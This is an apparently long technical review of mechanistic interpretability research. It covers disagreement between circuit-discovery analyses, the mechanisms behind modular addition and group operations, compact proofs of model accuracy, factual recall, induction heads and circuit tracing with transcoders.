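The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks whether two competent analysts studying the same model would give the same account of that logic. The study is a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers repeat an analysis with every combination of defensible choices.

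Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the IOI task and pre-registered the choices, which included the search method, the type of ablation, the measure of success and the prompts. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Only 7,561 of these produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether few or many components are involved. The disagreement rate is

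F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of circuits and n is the number that led to a particular statement. The sum covers all the statements. F is the probability that two randomly chosen circuits lead to different statements, and it was 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41% of the total, was "early layers, many components". The next, with 28%, was "late layers, few components".

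Mahale says these two statements contradict each other, but they could describe parts of one mechanism. In the account by Wang and colleagues, some heads detect the repeated name and later heads copy the other name. A search that keeps few connections might find mostly the later heads. The circuits did vary in size, with 2,492 having 10 connections and 2,067 having 10,000. This difference in size also makes the median overlap of 4% less surprising, because a circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has an overlap of only 0.1% with it.

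But size doesn't explain all the disagreement. When Mahale reduced the statement to early, middle or late layers and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. The largest circuits lower that average because they all led to the same statement. With the full statement, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed at every size up to 2,000 connections. The measure of success was the most influential choice, but requiring everyone to use the same one reduced the overall rate of disagreement only to 59.4%.

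The comparison with random circuits also depends on size. Overall, random circuits with the same mix of sizes disagreed in 67.7% of pairs, less often than the real ones. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every head and MLP layer in the model, so it always leads to the same statement. Among circuits of equal size, the real ones disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%. The search therefore finds something about the model, but not enough to make the statement reliable. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if a large majority of defensible analyses, such as 80%, lead to it.

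### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, which seems to conflict with the result from Pythia. The studies differed in several ways:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copying a random word | Choosing the right name (IOI) |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of words | Search method, ablation, measure, prompts and more |
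| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the model's, except in the smallest model | Average from 51% to 95%, depending on size |
| Test of function | Does the circuit work on other inputs? | Do two circuits get the same examples right? |

The last two rows probably matter most. Mahale's conclusion rests on Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two circuits for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

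Suppose two circuits are each right on 95% of examples and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 90.5% of examples, the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Mahale's kappa of 0.015 therefore shows that the circuits make unrelated mistakes. It doesn't imply that they use different mechanisms when they are right. Bayat Makou and colleagues also report a kappa near zero for circuits from the same frequency band, although the circuits worked almost equally well on each other's test data. They interpret the low kappa as a sign that the mistakes vary from one search to the next.

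Mahale's smallest circuits were right only about half of the time, while GPT-2 small rarely gets the task wrong. These circuits may well differ in what they compute, but they explain the model's behaviour poorly, so they hardly count as rival explanations that both pass the tests. Mahale's results are strong evidence that an analyst's choices can determine what a regulator reads, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 small has many equally good and incompatible explanations. A direct test would be to keep only the accurate circuits and check whether they work on each other's inputs.

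### Alternative groups of neurons

Yavuz's *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) brings exhaustive testing to pre-trained language models by limiting each search to 12 neurons, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, but the model preferred "Simba" when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on a simpler question about who the main character is.

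Across three models, this worked in 28 of 32 cases, and usually a few of the neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had a small lead, but in only 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger leads after seeing some of the data and treats the pattern as exploratory.

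The pattern may come from simple arithmetic. If the neurons' effects roughly add up, two separate subsets can each overcome the lead only if all 12 neurons together have at least about twice the effect needed. This is more likely when the lead is small, whether or not an unsure model has more mechanisms. The two subsets are incompatible explanations only if someone claims that one of them is the only place where the model represents Simba.

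Separately trained networks can also need different explanations. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) examined 50 models of the fruit fly's visual system that share the same wiring plan and learned the same task. In 25 of them, a search found a small set of cell types that could reproduce the normal tuning of the fly's motion-detecting cells. These explanations don't conflict, because they describe different networks, but they give reason not to treat one trained network's circuit as the circuit for a task.

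### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that uniqueness may not matter in practice if an explanation lets people predict and control the model. This is true for some purposes. Someone who only wants the model to answer "Simba" can use either of two subsets of neurons. But other purposes can depend on how the explanations differ. A developer who wants to disable a behaviour and knows only about head P will fail if head Q can perform the same function. A regulator who receives one filing about early layers and another about late layers doesn't know which layers to monitor.

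Another reply is that the stable part of an explanation is more abstract than a list of connections. The Pythia results support this, because the shared core contained disproportionately many previous-token heads and, in the larger models, induction heads. The explanation that earlier heads record the preceding token and later heads use this to copy therefore still held when many of the connections were replaced. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections that most of them find.

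Making a statement vaguer doesn't guarantee stability. Mahale's simplest statement for overseers named only early, middle or late layers, and 57.3% of pairs still disagreed. A layer's position is a poor guide to what its components do, so a statement about roles might have been more stable, but Mahale didn't test one. A statement can also be too abstract. "The network computes XOR" is compatible with every explanation Méloux and colleagues found in their main example, but it only restates the behaviour.

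Combining several criteria should eliminate more rivals than using one. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework by Vilas and colleagues (2024), who draw on cognitive neuroscience and argue for testing explanations at several levels. The evidence partly supports this. In Dhawan's study, four of the six circuits examined failed a further check on the strength of the cells' responses. In another of Yavuz's experiments, on capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. Replacing the selected neurons' activity with values from questions about other cities also had almost no effect, so there was no sign that they carried anything specific to the question. The zeroing test alone could have led a researcher to conclude that they carried the answer.

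An extra criterion helps only if it tests something the others don't. Méloux and colleagues applied their criteria separately, so nobody knows how many of the 85 circuits would also pass a completeness test. The tests may also reject every candidate. The published IOI circuit, for example, failed all three of the statistical tests that Shi and colleagues applied.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest choosing between rivals by their explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One is simplicity, which they say can be measured by the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. In the XOR network, none of them helps choose between the two neurons that could hold "A or B", because the explanations are identical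 apart from the neuron they name. Simplicity can also favour the wrong explanation. The 13-head version of the IOI circuit was simpler and more faithful than the 26-head version, but it left out heads that affect the model's answer.

Another virtue is being hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation E has this virtue if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

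where accuracy is the probability of the observed data if E is true. This penalises the kind of excuse that can be added to save any theory. But several explanations can meet the condition at once, and the result depends on which data the researcher includes. If the data come only from normal runs of the model with heads P and Q, then {P} and {Q} both meet it. The complete circuit {P, Q} doesn't, because dropping either head makes it simpler at no cost. If the data include runs in which the researcher has removed P or Q, {P} and {Q} make wrong predictions and {P, Q} can win.

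Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a virtue that is more useful here, fruitfulness, which is an explanation's success on data that was unavailable when the explanation was proposed. Fruitfulness can decide between rival explanations only if they predict different results for the new data, as the two accounts of factual recall did for the year prompt in the Louvre experiment.

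## How have partial explanations of small networks been completed?

Researchers have come closest to complete explanations with small networks trained on a single mathematical task. The best-studied task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. With p = 7, for example, 3 + 6 gives 2. The first detailed explanation of a network that does this was testable from the start, but one of its steps was a filler term.

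### Adding with waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon answered those pairs correctly, and much later it began to get the other 70% right too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network treats each number as an angle. Let w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network then works in three steps:

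1. The embedding, which gives each token its starting vector, places a and b on a circle at the points (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these points into the point for the sum, which has the coordinates
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb
3. The final matrices give each possible answer c the score
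   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) · sin wc

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores. For 3 + 6 with p = 7, two frequencies give the following:

| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
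| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With the first frequency alone, the right answer leads by only 0.38. Adding the second increases the lead to 1.60, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer.

The real network used five frequencies. If the explanation is right, removing any of the five should hurt performance, and removing all the others should not. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else from the logits lowered it by 70%. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. The explanation also let the researchers measure how much the network relied on these waves at each stage of training, and they found that the wave mechanism had formed well before the sudden improvement on unseen pairs.

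Step 3 is fully explained, because it only requires multiplying by fixed weights, and Nanda and colleagues found those weights. Step 2 is harder because the network must multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, but a neuron in this network only adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero (ReLU). They showed that the right products come out of the MLP layer, but not how its neurons produce them. "Combine" was therefore a filler term, although they describe the algorithm in their abstract as fully reverse engineered.

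### The clock and the pizza

A slightly different network may not need to multiply. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with p = 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. They called the algorithm above the "clock" and found that the networks with constant attention used a different one, the "pizza".

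The pizza algorithm starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two points, which only requires addition. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle. The line has half the angle of the sum, so the MLP layer has to double it. The scores are then:

- **Clock:** cos(w(a + b − c))
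- **Pizza:** |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both algorithms pick the right answer, but the pizza's score also depends on how far apart a and b are. With p = 7 and k = 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 1 + 1 and 3 + 6. The pizza gives it 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, because the points for 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre. A second frequency helps here too, because with k = 2 the points for 3 and 6 are next to each other and the score is 0.90.

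The right answer's logit should therefore depend on a − b in the pizza but not in the clock. Zhong and colleagues scored the logit's independence from a − b on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.85 with ordinary attention and 0.17 with constant attention. They also checked whether a small change to the vector for a affects the output in the same way as the same change to the vector for b. It should in the pizza, which uses only the sum of the two vectors, but generally not in the clock, which multiplies them. The similarity was 33% with ordinary attention and 99% with constant attention.

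When the researchers varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. But only 34% of all the one-layer transformers the researchers trained arranged the numbers in circles, and explaining the rest was left for future work. A good explanation of one network therefore did not explain how transformers in general do modular addition.

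### The MLP layer as numerical integration

The explanation of the pizza algorithm also contained a filler term, "double the angle", which doesn't specify how neurons do it. Zhong and colleagues gave one possible method, based on the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. This was a how-possibly account, and they noted that real networks did something more complicated.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a pattern in the weights that explains the doubling. Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency, and each has an angle φ that determines which direction on the circle activates it most. The angle in the neuron's output weights is almost exactly 2φ. For a given frequency, the neurons' combined output is close to an integral over φ from −π to π:

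∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The layer approximates the area under this curve with rectangles, as in introductory calculus. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. The neuron's angle determines the rectangle's position, and the size of the neuron's weights determines the rectangle's width.

When a + b and c are both 0, the exact area is 0.667. Eight neurons with evenly spaced angles would give 0.785, and sixteen would give 0.693. The network in the paper had 512 neurons for four frequencies, and its error was between 3% and 5%.

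Yip and colleagues also tested the pizza formula on the network's complete logits, and it did worse than expected. It accounted for 86% of the variation, while the clock formula accounted for 98%, although this network had constant attention and could not be a clock. They traced the difference to a second, weaker frequency in each neuron, usually twice the main one. Its contribution to the score is proportional to

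−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

This raises the right answer's score when a and b are nearly opposite and lowers it when they are close together, which evens out the pizza's dependence on a − b and makes the total look like a clock.

Zhong and colleagues had noticed these doubled frequencies but thought they played little part in the final predictions. Without them, the network was still right 99.7% of the time. They had also found that the pizza formula fitted almost perfectly, but only when they kept one circle at a time, which removed the doubled frequencies. The doubled frequencies hardly affect which answer scores highest, but they do affect its margin over the others, so whether they belong in the explanation depends on which of these behaviours it is meant to explain.

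Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. The error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies those 100 networks used. The explanation covers most of the networks they trained. It applies only to constant attention, so it doesn't fill the gap in the network Nanda and colleagues studied, which had ordinary attention.

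### One algorithm behind the variants?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. That algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5.

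A prime number such as 7 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but the waves can still narrow down the answer. In the table for 3 + 6, the first frequency gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and the second gives them to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets and propose that each neuron is active only on approximate cosets or combinations of them.

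This proposal led to the new prediction that, if the network's frequencies are random, the number it needs for a clear lead should grow only with the logarithm of p. By the proposal's formula, four frequencies are enough at p = 59 for an even chance that the right answer leads every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. Multiplying p by 100 raises the requirement only to eight. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks for a wide range of p, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely. Their theory also fits the exception of networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which use every available frequency. Adding either a layer or a trainable embedding greatly reduces the number.

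The abstract algorithm deliberately leaves out how the weights compute each wave, so it can't replace the explanation by Yip and colleagues. The clock and the pizza still differ in their individual operations, which respond differently to small changes in the input. "Narrow down the answer with several waves" is a mechanism schema, in the sense of Machamer and colleagues, for the networks where someone has filled in the operations.

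Modular multiplication shows how a sketch can remain incomplete because researchers describe the network in the wrong terms. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a network trained on this task used all frequencies about equally, and didn't attempt a full interpretation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the waves only looked so numerous because earlier researchers had arranged the numbers in the order suited to addition. With p = 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 (modulo 7):

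| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so you can multiply them by adding the exponents and looking up 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by these exponents, only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns multiplication into addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a very different kind of network, which generates images of the answers, also adds using similar waves and the same trigonometric identities.

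### Two explanations of one network

Modular addition is an example of a group operation. A group is a set of things that can be combined and undone, such as rotations or rearrangements of objects. Five objects have 120 possible rearrangements, called permutations, and researchers have trained small networks to predict which permutation results from doing two of them in sequence.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks by generalising the wave account. A group can be represented by matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two members of the group. They proposed that the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each answer c with

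trace(ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c⁻¹))

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c is the right answer. In modular addition, each matrix is a rotation and the formula becomes 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the score from the wave account.

For permutations of five objects, scores based on two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Removing the rest did not increase the loss. But Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how a ReLU layer multiplies matrices, so their explanation had the same gap as the original account of modular addition.

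In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same kind of network and found almost no evidence of matrix multiplication. Their explanation involves cosets, which are sets of permutations with something in common, such as moving object 1 to place 5.

Suppose the first permutation moves object 1 to place 3. The combination moves it to place 5 only if the second permutation moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers. One is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where the first permutation puts object 1. The other takes the same values with the opposite sign, depending on which place's object the second permutation moves to place 5. The sum is zero exactly when the combination moves object 1 to place 5. With enough of these checks, the network can identify the whole combined permutation.

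Stander and colleagues tested this by altering 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one of the two numbers should stop them from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0% when they did this. Reversing both should change nothing, and accuracy stayed at 100%. They also predicted that replacing ReLU, which discards negative totals, with an absolute value would improve the networks. The loss did fall, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect. They argued that much of the evidence for the matrix account fitted the coset account equally well, because a network that counts shared cosets produces logits that correlate with the traces.

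Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both accounts were incomplete. (This is a different team from the one that replied to Makelov and colleagues.) The coset account specifies when the two numbers cancel but not what they should be when they don't, and many values consistent with the account would make the network fail. It also omits the bias, a constant that these networks add to each logit.

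In their unified account, the network uses a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For permutations of five objects, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network needs a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. Permutations that move a given vector to the same place give the same value, which is why Stander and colleagues saw cosets. The values also come from the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had claimed.

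Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learned one set of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues also explained this difference by calculating that the common set needs at least 25 neurons and the rare set at least 100.

They also repeated the interventions by Stander and colleagues on a network where the coset account could not be true, and the effects were in the same direction. The original results therefore supported the coset account only weakly, although different results could have refuted it.

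This is probably the disagreement between two teams that Ayonrinde and Jaburi described, since Jaburi worked on the unified account. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which calls for continuous review of interpretability findings, opens with the same disagreement and cites the same three papers. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results; guidelines based on what people learn there; and a system for tracking which claims depend on which evidence.

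A platform of this kind might have helped, because Stander and colleagues couldn't replicate some of the earlier evidence. But Lan and colleagues blame the conflict on inconsistent methods that made the two studies impossible to compare. That doesn't fit the case well, because Stander and colleagues deliberately copied the earlier set-up, and Wu and colleagues compared the two accounts in detail. Wu and colleagues resolved the conflict by finding structure that both teams had missed, which better reporting alone would not have revealed.

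### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues measured how complete each account was using compact proofs, a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues' *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A researcher turns an explanation into a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the network's weights. A mathematical argument guarantees that the true accuracy is at least this high, even if the explanation is wrong.

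Without an explanation, one can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on every input, which makes a very long proof, or prove almost immediately that its accuracy is at least 0%. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher proven minimum accuracy, or both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the method because it assesses an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

Gross and colleagues tried to complete partial explanations of 151 small networks that take four integers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention head and no MLP layer. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number one smaller, and it copies what it attends to. For the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention, more than the three 49s combined.

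They wrote 102 proofs, which used this explanation to different degrees. The table shows four. The "unexplained dimensions" are the numbers that someone would still have to look up or measure to fully describe the network's behaviour.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Treat the paths through the network separately | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
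| Also use the way attention grows with the number | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

Using more of the explanation made the proofs far shorter but also lowered the accuracy they could guarantee. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part about copying, and they didn't understand in detail how the weights do the copying. The last two rows also show that the same explanation can give 70% or 35%, depending on the skill of whoever writes the proof.

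For the group networks, Wu and colleagues built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, they calculated the right answer's lead in the idealised network and an upper limit on how much smaller that lead could be in the real one. If the lead is 5 and could shrink by at most 3, the real network has to be right. If it could shrink by 6, they can't count that input as correct in their proof.

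They tested 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, nearly all of which were perfectly accurate:

| Basis of the proof | Average proved accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Unified account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not reported |

The 50.4% is an average over two very different groups. The unified account gave a result near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the account in specific ways. For example, some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. The average for the other 55 was 91.7%. The failed proofs showed that the explanation was wrong or incomplete for nearly half of the networks, which none of the earlier observations about cosets and matrices had revealed.

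The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence because Wu and colleagues wrote that proof themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. A high minimum is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that nobody has found a good proof.

### Why small errors add up

A proof has to assume that the unexplained parts take the most harmful values possible, whereas causal scrubbing replaces their activity with activity from random inputs.

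Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small contributions to a logit, each either +0.1 or −0.1. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1 in size. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the total is 10. If the right answer leads by 5 and the signs are unrelated, the network will almost never make a mistake, but a proof that it answers correctly fails unless someone can show that enough of the contributions cancel.

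Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified three matrices that together determine where the head attends. Each simplification caused only a small error, but the worst-case error for the product of the three was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. Multiplying out the matrices would have solved the problem but made the proof longer. Similarly, for the numerical integration account, Yip and colleagues could prove only upper bounds of 48% to 70% on the error, depending on the frequency, although the actual error was at most 5%.

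Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, an account could describe everything a person would want to know about a mechanism and still not lead to a useful proof. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior, which would be easier to obtain but would not be proofs.

### What the tasks made possible

The mathematics of these tasks gave researchers precise candidates for the missing steps. Nanda and colleagues could look for trigonometric identities, and Stander and colleagues could check every neuron against all 156 subgroups of the permutations of five objects. The tasks also have exact definitions, so researchers knew which inputs and answers belonged to the target behaviour. They could run the networks on all 14,400 pairs of permutations, or all 16.8 million lists of four numbers, without missing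 any unusual inputs.

Even so, these studies made the most progress when rival explanations predicted different results. Testing whether the logits depended on a − b distinguished the clock explanation from the pizza explanation, because only the pizza formula contains a − b. The correlation between logits and traces was no help in choosing between the matrix and coset explanations, since both predicted it.

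Even with these advantages, it was not obvious when an explanation was finished. Stander and colleagues wrote that they had completely reverse engineered their networks, but later work found structure they had missed. Yip and colleagues described the MLP layer as the final black box in modular addition, which is true only for networks with constant attention.

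## What happened when researchers tried to fill in accounts of language models?

Language models offer researchers few of the advantages of small mathematical tasks, but researchers have tried to complete some of the field's best-known sketches. One of these is the sketch from the Louvre example, which says that an MLP layer looks up the fact.

### Factual recall

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues located the lookup using a form of denoising called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer favoured "Seattle". They then restored the original activity one place at a time. Restoring the MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the landmark's name, did much to recover the answer. They also changed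 the weights of one such layer to make the model give a different answer, which seemed to confirm the location.

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should predict which layer is best to edit. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found almost no relationship between tracing results and editing success. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had shown little effect.

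This makes successful edits weak evidence about where a fact is stored, though it doesn't refute the tracing result, because restoring activity and changing weights are different interventions. An edit can leave the old fact in place and add a stronger signal for the new answer, so it may work far from wherever the fact was. That matters for the wider thesis that MLP weights hold facts in something like a key-value memory, because the success of editing methods had made that thesis plausible, according to Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), who reassess it. Bau Lab's course notes, *Factual Association*, also report the criticism that recall involves many layers and parameters, so an edit in one place often changes a fact only partially.

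None of this work explained how the layers do the lookup. In December 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Fact Finding*, five posts about that step. The team studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. Athletes' names are a good test because many people share a first name or a surname, so the model has to combine the two.

The team could describe what happens before and after the lookup. Early attention layers bring the parts of a name together at its last token. Several MLP layers then produce a vector from which a simple linear map can extract the sport. This fits the broader account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), where attention heads in later layers extract the requested attribute from the subject's position.

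The team isolated five MLP layers that could do the lookup without the rest of the model, with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. But it couldn't explain what their neurons were doing. It ruled out some simple hypotheses and found that no single layer or small group of neurons was responsible for the lookup. Cutting the connections between the layers damaged the result, which showed that the layers depended on each other. The researchers concluded that they had mostly failed at the ambitious version of their goal.

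The researchers suspect that there may be little left to find. A rule for modular addition covers pairs of numbers that the network has never seen, but knowing the sports of 1,000 athletes tells you very little about the next one. Any full account of the lookup therefore has to contain something close to the full list of athletes and their sports. In the worst case, the layers scramble each name into an arbitrary code, and training adjusts the weights until each code produces the right sport. The intermediate activity would have no meaning that a person could describe. The researchers also trained toy networks to give arbitrary labels to pairs of numbers, and found no meaningful intermediate steps even though they had all the data.

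The team recommends treating these layers as a large table that converts names into vectors, much as the embedding converts single tokens. "Looks up" is still a filler term in this account, but the inputs and outputs are now specific enough to test. The evidence comes mainly from facts about athletes and sports, and the team doesn't expect the account to hold for facts that take several steps to work out.

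### In-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to make better predictions by using earlier parts of a text. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, produce most in-context learning in transformers. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

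"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" draws its best evidence from small models without MLP layers. In these models, ablating induction heads reduced the score for how much earlier text improves predictions, while ablating most other heads increased it. The increase can occur because some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of the language or from the earlier text. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, the earlier text can improve predictions more, and the score rises. The score can therefore change even if the mechanism for using earlier text stays the same.

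People also use "in-context learning" in a more specific sense, to mean picking up a task from a few examples. After "hot → cold, big → small, tall →", a model should continue with "short". Copying an earlier token can't produce that answer. Eric Todd and colleagues had identified a different group of attention heads whose combined output seems to represent the task. Adding this output, called a function vector, to the model's activity on a prompt without examples can make the model give opposites.

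Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads across 12 language models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). Ablating function-vector heads caused most of the loss in performance on tasks with examples, especially in the larger models. Few heads belonged to both groups, and the function-vector heads were typically in slightly later layers.

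The groups overlap somewhat, though. Function-vector heads tend to have fairly high induction scores, so a researcher who ablates the heads with the highest induction scores may also remove some function-vector heads and wrongly attribute their effect to induction. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads behave like induction heads earlier in training. They speculate that induction helps models learn the more complicated function-vector mechanism.

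Ablations like these also need a control for the number of heads removed. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a test with this control, in which researchers remove the 2% of heads in each layer that copy most strongly and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads. They remove a head by setting its output to zero, without changing its attention pattern.

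The original claim still holds for small attention-only models and for text that repeats itself, but it is probably wrong about how larger models learn tasks from examples. It was specific enough for an ablation to provide evidence against it, although part of the disagreement comes from using one name for two target behaviours. The newer account is also a sketch, since saying that a head "represents the task" doesn't explain how the heads work out the task from the examples or how later layers apply it.

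### Replacing the MLP layers

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a more readable copy of the whole model and traced individual prompts through it, rather than starting with one behaviour and looking for the parts responsible.

The copy is a replacement model, in which a transcoder takes over from the MLP layers. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it replaces a computation as well as describing activity. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

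ŷ_ℓ = W_{1→ℓ} a_1 + W_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + W_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ, a_k is the list of feature activations in layer k, and each W is a learned matrix. Training includes a sparsity penalty, as it does for a sparse autoencoder.

The researchers applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and to a small 18-layer research model. For the small model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

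A copy that disagrees with the original half of the time isn't a reliable explanation of it, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed numbers, and fix the attention patterns and the rescaling in layer normalisation at their original values. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because they inserted whatever was missing.

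### The graph for one prompt

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model reaches its output. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. The strength of the connection from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. Because the attention patterns are also fixed, the connections into a feature add up exactly to its input.

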